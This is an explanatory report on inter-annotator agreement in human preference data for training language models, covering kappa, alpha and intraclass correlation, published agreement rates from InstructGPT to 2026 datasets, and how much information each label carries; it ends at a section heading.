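# Inter-Annotator Agreement as a Measure of Usable Judgment Signal

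## What does an agreement rate measure, and why does AI training depend on it?

Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which people who judge the same items separately reach the same judgments. Psychologists and physicians have long measured it to check rating scales and diagnoses, and linguists use it to check collections of labelled text. AI companies now train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on people's judgments of the models' answers, and they treat the agreement rate as a sign of how much a model can learn from those judgments. A rater is anyone who scores an item or says which of two items is better, and the literature also calls raters annotators, labelers, judges or graders.

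### Demonstrations and comparisons

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This stage, called pre-training, produces a fluent program that often fails to do what a user asks. People then correct it in two ways. They can write example answers for the model to imitate, called demonstrations, or read answers the model has produced and say which is better, called preference comparisons. The two are easy to combine. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a game-playing program started with demonstrations to imitate and received comparisons of its own play during training.

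The classic example for language is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team of about 40 contractors helped train it. The contractors first wrote demonstrations, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is a user's request). The model then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so each ranking yields many comparisons for little extra reading.

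From those comparisons OpenAI trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between the numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. Raters take no part in this step, so their preferences can reach the language model only through the reward model's scores.

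Using a reward model saves human time. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the method on Atari games and simulated robots, where a program learning by trial and error needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their raters compared pairs of clips a second or two long, took three to five seconds per choice, and gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did. The researchers split the vote when a rater called two clips equally good and discarded pairs the rater could not compare. They also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. Under that assumption, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring clip never rises above 95%, however far apart the two scores are.

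The more raters disagree about two answers, the closer together the answers' scores are. If 80% of raters would choose answer A over answer B, A's fitted lead settles at ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, given enough labels. If raters split evenly, the lead settles at zero, and training on the scores doesn't push the language model toward either answer. When only one rater sees a pair, the record shows that rater's choice but not how many others would have chosen differently. Developers can recover that information only by giving some of the pairs to a second rater and counting how often the two match.

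Comparisons still matter in 2026. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for the whole procedure, the dominant way of closing the gap that pre-training leaves. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, so they depend on the raters just as much. According to Lambert (2025), in the regularly updated online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, AI-written demonstrations have largely replaced human-written ones, but the leading laboratories still value human preference data highly.

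The case for relying on judgments is that people can often recognise good work that they could not produce. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for such tasks. Nobody can demonstrate how to steer a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape, but a person can see whether it has done a backflip, and about an hour of such feedback was enough to teach one. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that many of the Meta researchers developing the chatbot initially preferred demonstrations, because each one carries a denser signal. The researchers concluded that a model which imitates demonstrations can write no better than the best raters, whereas raters can usefully compare answers that are better than they could write. They added that raters arguably diverge less when they compare than when they write. This reasoning assumes that evaluation is easier than generation, and frequent disagreement over the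 same two answers is a reason to ask whether it is.

### From the agreement rate to kappa

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgment. Ouyang and colleagues report a rate of 72.6%, give or take 1.5 points, for the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data. Their reward model predicted those raters' choices 72.4% of the time. The two figures nearly match, but *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics for language research, cites work that warns against treating human agreement as a hard limit on the performance of models trained on such labels.

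With three or more raters, "agreement" needs a definition. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favour their own output, reports that all three raters agreed in 81% of cases. This is a stricter measure than the agreement rate, because two raters can still match when the third dissents. The average rate between two raters in that study must therefore be between 81% and 87%.

Raw agreement also has no natural zero. Two people who flip coins instead of reading will agree on half of all two-way comparisons. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, kappa, which is now the commonest chance-corrected statistic for categories:

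kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The observed term is the agreement rate. The expected term is how often the two raters would match if their answers had nothing to do with the items, calculated from how often each rater uses each answer. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. A negative value means the raters matched less often than expected by chance.

When software shuffles the order of the two responses in a preference comparison, two raters who judge the content will each pick the first response about half the time, so their expected agreement by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. An agreement rate of 73%, close to InstructGPT's, then gives a chance-corrected agreement of (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

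The same 73% agreement rate can give a lower or higher kappa, depending on how often the raters would match by chance. If two raters see the responses in each pair in the same order and both pick the first one 70% of the time out of habit, they would match by chance on 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²), and their kappa would be 0.36. Allowing ties can raise kappa by making chance matches less common. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of when chatbots should use what they have stored about a user, 18% of the retained judgments were ties. Two raters who chose ties that often and split their other choices evenly would match by chance on only 37% of pairs, so 73% agreement would give a kappa of 0.57.

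### High agreement with a kappa of zero

The correction has the largest effect when nearly every item gets the same answer. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI assistants apply a user's stored preference only in situations where it fits. Two raters checked a sample of the materials. One question was whether the user's request was natural and answerable in each of 400 situations. The first rater accepted 397 of them and the second accepted 394. They gave the same verdict on 391, an agreement rate of 97.75%.

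Two raters who said yes that often would agree at about the same rate without reading anything. The expected agreement is 0.9925 × 0.985 for a shared yes plus 0.0075 × 0.015 for a shared no, which comes to 97.77%. Kappa is therefore (0.97750 − 0.97773) / (1 − 0.97773), or −0.010. It is below zero because one rater rejected three situations and the other rejected six, with no overlap.

The two raters also answered four other questions. The chance figures below, except the 97.77%, can be calculated from the results that Lu and colleagues report.

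| Question put to the two raters | Judgments | Agreement rate | Expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the preference apply in this situation? | 400 | 99.25% | about 50% | 0.985 |
| Is this candidate reply acceptable? | 1,580 | 87.72% | about 55% | 0.728 |
| Are the two situations a properly controlled pair? | 200 | 99.50% | 99.50% | 0.000 |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 400 | 97.75% | 97.77% | −0.010 |
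| Is the preference still valid? | 400 | 100% | 100% | undefined |

The candidate replies had the lowest agreement rate of the five and the second-highest kappa. Acceptable and unacceptable replies were both common, so the raters had to tell them apart to agree. In the last row, both raters said yes every time, so the kappa formula becomes zero divided by zero.

Both numbers for the answerability question are correct, and which one matters depends on the use. The 97.75% agreement is decent evidence that nearly all the requests are sound, since two raters working separately each accepted at least 98.5% of them. Kappa matters more for finding the unsound ones, where the raters made nine rejections and agreed on none. But with so few rejections, kappa is very sensitive to small changes. It would have been 0.21 if the raters' rejections had overlapped on one request, and 0.66 if they had overlapped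 on three.

Researchers with lopsided data therefore often report something other than kappa. *Play Favorites* reports its raw agreement of 81% because chance correction has known problems with skewed labels. James describes alternatives that compute chance agreement differently, including an early coefficient called S, which assumes that every category is equally likely. On the 400 answerability judgments, S is 0.955. Shuffling the order in preference comparisons mostly avoids the problem because it keeps the two choices about equally common. S and kappa then coincide, and a raw agreement rate is much easier to interpret than it is for a yes-or-no question with a rare "no".

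### Scales, scores and missing ratings

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who sort the same items into unordered categories. Fleiss's version allows more than two raters, provided that every item gets the same number of ratings. Many projects do not meet these conditions. Large projects often divide the items among many raters, each of whom sees only a fraction, and many projects ask for grades. InstructGPT's raters, for example, also scored the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 7, where the disagreement between a 6 and a 7 is smaller than between a 1 and a 7.

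Krippendorff's alpha, developed for the analysis of media content, suits these cases. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two answers, so near misses can count as small disagreements. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing data. For unordered categories with two raters and no missing data, it is usually close to Cohen's kappa. They differ slightly because alpha estimates chance from both raters' answers pooled together, while kappa uses each rater's own distribution of answers.

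The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between raters or error. Ordinary correlation is a poor substitute because two raters' scores can correlate perfectly even if one rater always gives two points more and they never agree. That two-point offset lowers the "absolute agreement" form of the intraclass correlation. Because the statistic is a share, it also depends on how varied the items are. If rater differences and error add a variance of 1, the intraclass correlation is 0.80 when the items' true quality has a variance of 4, and 0.50 when it has a variance of 1.

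A reader also has to know whether an intraclass correlation describes one rater or the average of several. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine raters scored 300 AI-written responses, and the intraclass correlation for their averaged scores was 0.996. Averaging reduces the effect of individual errors, so the averaged scores have a higher intraclass correlation than a single rater's scores. If a single rater has an intraclass correlation of r, the average of k raters has one of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Solving for r gives about 0.965 for a single rater in that study, close to the mean correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters. The two figures are similar because these raters hardly differed, but if the figure for a single rater were 0.50, the figure for the average of nine would be 0.90.

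### "Moderate" and "substantial"

Papers often describe kappa values in words, and most use the labels that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. They called values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", but offered no evidence for these cut-offs. For a two-way comparison in shuffled order, "moderate" begins at an agreement rate of about 70% and "substantial" at about 80%.

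InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale and "fair to good" on Joseph Fleiss's. A common rule for Krippendorff's alpha is to discard data below 0.667, which would exclude these labels. Ouyang and colleagues called the agreement "quite high", given the task's difficulty.

Fixed bands are also unreliable because kappa varies with the number of categories. Two raters who are each right 85% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent and evenly spread, get a kappa of 0.49 with two equally common categories and 0.69 with ten. The first counts as "moderate" and the second as "substantial", although the raters are equally accurate. James notes that the thresholds are not generally accepted, and cites a proposal to use replication instead, comparing an agreement figure with the one a fresh set of raters achieves on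 the same task. Until that becomes usual, readers can learn more from the figure, the name of the statistic and the number of categories than from a label such as "moderate".

### Agreement, self-consistency, accuracy and validity

An agreement rate compares different raters, whereas self-consistency is how often one rater gives the same judgment when shown the same item again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better", and the researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences. With so few comparisons, the overall figure is uncertain by about 11 points either way, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be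 due to chance. Still, this many reversals would not surprise people who work with such data. *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's RLHF Book, lists drift during and after labelling among the standard defects of preferences, along with their dependence on context and framing.

Low self-consistency lowers agreement, since a rater who reverses a third of her own choices will often differ even from someone with identical taste. But low agreement does not imply low self-consistency, because two people with opposite tastes can each be perfectly self-consistent and never agree. In the memory study, nobody could have measured agreement between raters in the usual sense, because each participant judged answers to their own questions, written with their own personal details. If a stranger had judged the same answers and chosen differently, that would not have shown that either of them was mistaken.

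Label accuracy is the probability that a rater's judgment matches the correct answer, so it makes sense only where a correct answer exists. *Play Favorites* measured accuracy separately from agreement. It mixed in deliberately damaged answers that deserved low scores, and it compared its raters with a more expert team on a random set of 210 items. The experts' scores served as the correct answers, though they too were human judgments. Two raters who agree may both be wrong, so estimating accuracy from an agreement rate requires an assumption about whether their mistakes are independent.

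Judgments are valid if they track the quality they are meant to measure. Raters told to prefer whichever answer cites more sources would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would be a poor guide to which answer is true. James points out that high agreement can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines, and low agreement from real ambiguity in the material. Validity is harder to check for preference data because nobody can write down what the labels should match. Lambert describes comparisons as a proxy for preferences that developers cannot state as a formula.

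InstructGPT illustrates how raters can agree on labels that are not valid. Its raters had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the users wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they could guess wrong. When two raters misread a request in the same way, the agreement rate goes up. The instructions also changed during the project. For the training data, raters were told to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, they were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers said were what they really cared about. If one answer in a pair was more helpful and the other more truthful, two careful raters following the training instructions would both choose the helpful one, and the reward model would be trained on a label that the company did not ultimately want.

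## How often do raters agree in language-model preference datasets?

Two people who compare the same pair of language-model answers prefer the same one about 60% to 80% of the time, according to most rates published by AI companies and academic groups since 2022. Some of that spread reflects real differences between tasks and raters, but much of it comes from how each project calculated agreement. Some projects dropped ties before calculating the rate, others offered four possible verdicts instead of two, and a few compared each rater with a group instead of another person.

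### From InstructGPT to HREF

Ouyang and colleagues reported that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second, "held-out" group, which OpenAI hired to test whether the model would please raters who had no part in training it, agreed 77.3% of the time (± 1.3 points).

OpenAI had chosen the first group partly for how often they agreed with its researchers when ranking sample answers and flagging sensitive text, with an informal cutoff of 75%. The held-out raters came from the same two suppliers and took no such test, yet they agreed with each other more often. The gap of 4.7 points is too large to be sampling error. Screening may still have helped, because the two groups may have judged different sets of answers, and raters agree more easily when comparing a good answer with a bad one. The training raters' figure also rests on a minority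 of the data, because Ouyang and colleagues saved money by having most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each. For comparison, they cite an earlier OpenAI study of summaries, in which researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, give or take 4 points.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a much lower figure for Anthropic, about 63%, and describes it as poor compared with OpenAI's. This is the agreement rate between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, not among the crowdworkers, and it comes from about 320 examples, which gives a margin of error of about five points either way.

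The crowdworkers and the researchers also judged replies under different conditions. Each crowdworker talked with the model and chose between two possible replies at each turn, so she knew what she had wanted from her own question. The researchers were judging replies to somebody else. Anthropic had selected the crowdworkers for the quality of their writing, let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. The dataset left out ties and the comparisons that crowdworkers had marked with the weakest preference, which should have raised the agreement rate by removing the closest calls. Even so, the largest reward model trained on these choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

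For the human evaluation in *Llama 2*, three raters judged each comparison on a seven-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Meta measured their agreement with a different statistic, Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical. Meta chose it because it found Gwet's measures the most stable across different situations. The values ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on which two models the raters were comparing, and were lower when the models were more evenly matched.

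*HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, collected four judgments for each pair of answers. Fifty people took a qualifying test of ten easy pairs, and the 16 who became raters each got at least nine right. Their agreement averaged about 67% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. These are leave-one-out rates, which compare each rater with the other raters of the same pair taken together. They are usually higher than agreement rates between two individuals, because a majority's choice varies less than a single rater's. For example, if every rater picks the more popular answer 75% of the time, two raters agree on 62.5% of pairs, while one rater agrees with the majority of three others on 67%.

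### The deep-research dataset

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of agreement. Deep-research systems search the web over many steps and then write a long report with citations. The dataset contains 5,651 comparisons between two such reports on the same question. Three experts from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, judged each comparison independently.

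The researchers controlled the quality of judgments more carefully than most. Each expert first practised on 20 pairs and had to match the researchers' verdicts on at least 80% of them. The software hid which system had written each report and shuffled the order. Experts read both reports in full, compared them on four qualities (fit to the question, usefulness, completeness and coherence), and wrote down the main reason for their choice. If the qualities favoured different reports, experts gave priority to fit to the question. The guidelines suggested 10 to 15 minutes per pair, and at that pace the whole dataset would take roughly 2,800 to 4,200 hours to read. One pair in 20 was a hidden test with a known answer, and experts who scored below 80% on these tests had to stop and retrain. The researchers also reviewed any batch with a Fleiss's kappa below 0.4.

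After all this, two experts agreed on an average of 71.4% of pairs of reports. Fleiss's kappa was 0.428 (95% confidence interval 0.412 to 0.444), and Cohen's kappa averaged 0.412 across pairs of experts. All three experts chose the same report 57.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Because the experts had to choose one of two reports, chance agreement between two experts is 50%, and 71.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.428.

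Agreement varied by subject. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but only 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. With chance at 50%, those values correspond to agreement rates of about 75%, 74%, 69% and 67%. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to how far a reader can verify the claims in each field. The gap of about eight points between law and the arts is small compared with the disagreement that remains in both, since about a quarter of the verdicts conflicted even on legal reports.

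The choice of pairs probably lowered the agreement rates. Before showing the experts any reports, the researchers discarded those with obvious errors or muddled citations and kept the two best for each question. They reasoned that a model would learn little about fine distinctions from a strong report paired with a weak one.

Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels, and their best model reached 65.68%. Whether it is a limit depends on how disagreement is distributed across pairs, because the model's task is to predict the majority vote of three experts. If experts in general were unanimous about some pairs and evenly divided about the rest, the majority vote on the divided pairs would be random, and no model could do better than 71.4%. If opinion instead split about 83 to 17 on every pair, two experts would still agree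 about 71% of the time, but a model that always chose the more popular report would match the majority vote 92% of the time. The real limit is presumably somewhere between these two figures, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine where.

### TaP and Social Arena

Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) found higher agreement when testing *TaP*, their method for generating preference data in Chinese. AI models labeled the dataset. To check the labels, three doctoral students with research interests in computer science judged 300 pairs of answers, choosing the first, the second or a tie. Agreement between each two students was 76.67%, 78.67% and 80.00%, each with a margin of just under five percentage points. Jin and colleagues note that earlier work commonly reports 60% to 75%.

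The students had an easier job than the deep-research experts. The answers came from 65 models, the largest with several hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. To get a varied set, the researchers sorted the answers to each prompt into five clusters and kept one from each, making sure to include GPT-4's. Many comparisons must therefore have paired a strong answer with a plainly weaker one. The students also shared a field, a language and a level of education. Six AI judges agreed with each other on roughly 90% to 96% of the pairs, more often than the students did.

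*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of social skill from Alibaba and Tsinghua University. In one example scene, two former colleagues meet in a café after one has founded a successful company and the other has stayed in a struggling department. Two models each play the same character and write what he thinks and says next. Raters then judge whether the first response is better, the second is better, both are good, or both are poor. The project gathered 17,676 votes on 5,702 scenes and spent $132,400 on recruiting and training raters, or about $7.50 per vote.

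All three raters gave the same verdict on 39.18% of the items, exactly two matched on 52.54%, and all three differed on 8.29%. Wang and colleagues do not convert these figures into an agreement rate between two raters, but it can be calculated from them. All three pairs of raters agree when all three verdicts match, and one pair in three agrees when only two match. The rate is therefore 39.18% + 52.54%/3, or about 57%. The project discarded the items on which all three raters differed, and the rate on the remaining items is about 62%.

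Whether 57% is good depends on the level expected by chance, and the published comparison with chance makes agreement look better than it is. Wang and colleagues assume that raters who guess would use all four verdicts equally often. Three such raters would be unanimous on 6.25% of items, and the observed 39.18% is more than six times that. But the actual raters chose the second response in 43.63% of votes and the first in 39.23%, leaving only about 17% for the two kinds of tie. Three raters guessing at those rates would be unanimous on 14% to 15% of items, so the observed figure is less than three times the chance level.

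Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also depends on the assumption that all four verdicts are equally common. Under that assumption, two raters guessing at random would agree 25% of the time, and an agreement rate of 57% would give a kappa of 0.42, close to the deep-research experts' 0.43. With the actual vote shares, chance agreement rises to 36–37% and kappa falls to 0.31–0.32.

On a sample of 152 items, the project's ordinary raters matched a reference verdict 83.55% of the time. Three experts had settled on each reference verdict after checking each other's work. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 57% agreement in the full dataset, because it measures how often raters matched a settled verdict rather than another rater. But two raters with that accuracy and independent errors would still agree on at least 70% of items, so the sample may have been easier, or the raters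 more careful.

### What ties and extra options do to the rate

The treatment of ties can change the agreement rate even when the raters and answers stay the same. Suppose one answer is visibly better in four-fifths of the pairs, and two raters agree on 80% of those. In the remaining fifth, the answers are so close that each rater would choose at random. If the raters have to pick one, they agree on 74% of all pairs. If they may declare a tie, and each does so on half of the close pairs, the rate falls to 71.5%, because one often declares a tie where the other picks a side. If the researchers then delete every pair that either rater called a tie, the rate rises to 78%.

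The way ties are counted has a larger effect in practice. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues collected people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Human raters agreed on 63% of first-turn answers when ties counted as a third verdict, and on 81% when ties were left out.

Dropping ties is defensible when the labels will train a reward model on clear choices, as OpenAI's did for InstructGPT. The instructions encouraged contractors to mark ties between answers of similar quality, but the training code ignored them. The published agreement rate of 72.6% is hard to interpret because it is unclear whether it includes ties. The kappa of about 0.45 assumes that it doesn't. If it counts ties as a third verdict and raters used that verdict on a tenth of the pairs, chance agreement is 41.5% and kappa is 0.53. Lv and colleagues did not allow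 ties. In their pilot studies, raters who could declare a tie did so mostly on borderline pairs, which then became the noisiest part of the data.

Additional answer options give raters more ways to disagree. Two *Social Arena* raters who judge two responses to be equal still disagree if one calls both good and the other calls both poor. A seven-point scale adds still more ways, since two raters can prefer the same response and disagree only about how much better it is.

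Agreement on scores for single responses is measured on yet another scale. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' ability to make their own decisions, had 468 online workers assess 900 responses, with an average of 5.2 assessments per response. Agreement between one worker and the mean of the others had an alpha of 0.320. This is weak but positive agreement, whereas a 32% agreement rate on two options would be worse than guessing. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, reached 0.583 against the mean of the workers. Part of the gap between the two alphas comes from noise in individual workers' scores.

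### The comparable figures

The table lists each agreement rate beside its chance level. The last column gives chance-corrected agreement, either as published or calculated from the agreement rate. Where the handling of ties is unclear, the calculation treats the rate as excluding them.

| Source and year | Task | Who rated, and raters per item | Ties | Statistic and value | Chance level | Beyond chance |
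|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization study, 2020 | Summaries | Researchers; at least 2 | Unclear | Agreement rate, 73 ± 4% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Answers to users' prompts | Screened contractors; usually 1, more for the rate | Allowed, then dropped in training | Agreement rate, 72.6 ± 1.5% | 50% without ties | 0.45 |
| Same, held-out group | Answers to users' prompts | Unscreened contractors; at least 2 | Unclear | Agreement rate, 77.3 ± 1.3% | 50% without ties | 0.55 |
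| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, 2022 | Replies in a conversation | One crowdworker against researchers | Dropped, with the weakest preferences | Agreement rate, about 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Answers from rival models | Human evaluators; 3 | Midpoint of a 7-point scale | Gwet's AC2, 0.37 to 0.55 | 0 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2023 | Chatbot answers, first turn | Human raters; at least 2 | Counted / dropped | Agreement rate, 63% / 81% | 33% / 50% | About 0.45 / 0.62 |
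| *HREF*, 2024 | Following instructions | Screened graduates; 4 | Unclear | Leave-one-out agreement, about 67% | 50% without ties | 0.34 |
| Jin and colleagues, 2025 | Chinese answers across university subjects | Doctoral students; 3 | Counted | Agreement rate, 78.4% on average | 33% to 50%, depending on how common ties were | 0.57 to 0.68 |
| *HumanAgencyBench*, 2025 | Scores for single responses | Online workers; 5.2 on average | Not applicable | Alpha against the others' mean, 0.320 | 0 | 0.32 |
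| Lv and colleagues, 2026 | Deep-research reports | Experts; 3 | Not allowed | Agreement rate, 71.4%; Fleiss's kappa, 0.428 | 50% | 0.43 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Responses in social scenes | Trained raters; 3 | Two kinds, both counted | Agreement rate, about 57% | 36% to 37% from actual vote shares | 0.31 to 0.32 |

A fair comparison includes only rates between two raters of the same kind who choose between two answers, with ties either banned or removed. On the most natural reading of the OpenAI figures, five rates qualify: 71.4%, 72.6%, 73%, 77.3% and 81%. It is therefore reasonable to expect agreement from the low 70s to about 80% for this kind of work, or roughly 0.4 to 0.6 after correcting for chance. Agreement between TaP's students falls within this percentage range even though they could declare ties.

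Differences in how agreement was measured do not explain all of the lower figures. Anthropic's 63% is the agreement rate between two different groups of people, so it cannot show how often the company's crowdworkers agreed with each other. But *HREF*'s 67% would probably be even lower if it measured agreement between individuals. *Social Arena* remains near the bottom of the table after the correction for its four verdicts, which suggests that its raters really differed more about social skill than the deep-research experts did about reports.

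The rate barely changed between 2022 and 2026. InstructGPT's training raters agreed on between 71.1% and 74.1% of comparisons, allowing for sampling error, which overlaps with the 70.6% to 72.2% implied by the confidence interval for the deep-research experts' kappa. But InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers from models that sometimes failed to follow a simple instruction, while the 2026 experts spent a quarter of an hour on two long reports that had already passed a quality filter. Better-prepared raters may have made up for harder comparisons, or the preparation may have made little difference. We can't tell which from the published rates, because none of these projects had a new group of raters repeat an older project's comparisons.

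## How much information does a label carry at a given agreement rate?

Two raters who agree on 73% of preference comparisons, a rate near the middle of the published range, disagree on the other 27%. If every pair has a correct answer, this disagreement alone limits how accurate the labels can be. Estimating how much a model can learn from each label also requires an assumption about how the raters' mistakes arise, and the estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

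### The highest accuracy that an agreement rate allows

When two raters choose different responses, one of them is wrong, so half of their labels on those pairs are correct. On the pairs where they agree, both labels could be correct. If a is the agreement rate, the average label accuracy of the two raters can therefore be no higher than

a × 1 + (1 − a) × 1/2 = (1 + a) / 2

At an agreement rate of 73%, the raters' average accuracy can be at most 86.5%, so at least 13.5% of the labels are wrong. This accuracy limit holds regardless of the raters' skill or whether they share mistakes, but accuracy can be far lower. If both raters were wrong on every pair where they agreed, their average accuracy would be 13.5% and their agreement rate would still be 73%, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

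When raters differ in taste, "correct" must be defined, for example as the response most people would choose. The limit then applies to how often a label matches that response.

### Bits per label

A more exact estimate needs a model of the raters. The simplest one assumes that both raters are right with the same probability p on every pair, and that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

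a = p² + (1 − p)²

For raters who do better than chance, an agreement rate of a gives a label accuracy of p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. An agreement rate of 73% therefore gives an accuracy of about 84%. When each response is equally likely to be the better one, 2a − 1 is also the raters' kappa.

If either of two responses is equally likely to be the better one, a label that is always right carries one bit of information, and a coin flip carries none. A label with accuracy p carries 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

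| Agreement rate | Kappa | Highest possible accuracy | Accuracy with independent, equal errors | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.06 | 76.5% | 62% | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 80% | 72% | 0.15 |
| 73% | 0.46 | 86.5% | 84% | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 90% | 89% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 95% | 95% | 0.70 |

As agreement drops, the information in a label falls much faster than its accuracy. Raters who agree 53% of the time are right on 62% of pairs, but it takes about eight of their labels to carry as much information as one label from raters who agree 73% of the time. The information per label, in bits, roughly follows kappa, so kappa is a better guide to a label's value than the raw agreement rate.

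Near chance, small errors in measuring agreement can also produce large errors in estimated label accuracy. An agreement rate of 53%, with a margin of three points either way, is compatible with a label accuracy anywhere from 50% to 67%.

The estimate also depends on how accurate the second rater is. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that human raters matched domain experts about 70% of the time. If the experts are always right, the raters' accuracy is 70% and each label carries 0.12 bits. If the experts make as many mistakes as the raters, each is right about 82% of the time and a label carries 0.31 bits.

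### Two ways to reach 73%

Some real pairs are harder to judge than others. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from summary comparisons that OpenAI published. In one, 22 raters split 11 to 11, and in the other, all 22 chose the same summary.

As with the deep-research reports, the same agreement rate can arise in two ways. A rate of 73% could come from errors spread evenly, with every rater 84% likely to be right on every pair. It could also come from errors concentrated on some pairs, with all raters right on 46% of pairs and guessing at random on the other 54%, where they agree half the time (46% + 27% = 73%).

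Extra votes help only when the errors are spread out across pairs. The majority of three raters is then right on 93% of pairs, up from 84% for one rater. When the errors are concentrated in pairs where raters are effectively guessing, a single label and the majority are both right 73% of the time, because the majority of three random guesses is no more accurate than one guess. A single label then carries 0.46 bits on average if the model can identify the clear pairs, and 0.16 bits if it can't.

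Many projects collect three votes per pair and report how often all three match, but this figure cannot show whether errors are spread evenly across pairs or concentrated in some of them. Three votes on two options either all match or split two to one, so at an agreement rate of a, the share of unanimous pairs is always (3a − 1)/2, or 59.5% when a is 73%. The unanimity figure that Lv and colleagues published for deep-research reports therefore adds almost nothing to their agreement rate. Four votes can help distinguish the two cases, because at 73% agreement, 11% of pairs would split two against two if errors were evenly spread, compared with 20% if they were concentrated.

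Another test is to compare a majority vote with an outside judge. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) did this for the OpenAI summaries. The raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. On pairs with enough votes, a single rater matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three matched it 77% of the time. If the researchers choose like any other rater, the match rate should rise to 78% when errors are spread evenly across pairs, and should not rise when errors are concentrated in certain pairs.

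The result is much closer to the prediction for evenly spread errors. Under the same assumption, it also means that at most about one in five pairs can be pure coin flips. That limit is sensitive to small changes, and would be two in five if the majority had matched the researchers 75% of the time.

A second comparison in the same study gives a similar result. On summaries from one of OpenAI's smaller models, two raters agreed 68.6% of the time, and a rater agreed with the combined vote of at least three others 74.4% of the time, give or take two points. For a panel of three, the expected rate is 74.4% if errors are spread evenly and 68.6% if they are concentrated. The exact match with the first figure is partly luck, given the margin. Researchers agreed with a single rater 77.7% of the time and with a panel 84.4% of the time. The expected rate for the panel is about 86% if errors are spread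 evenly and 78% if they are concentrated. Panels also did better than single raters on summaries from two other models, but the margins there are too wide to show which explanation fits better.

### More votes or more pairs

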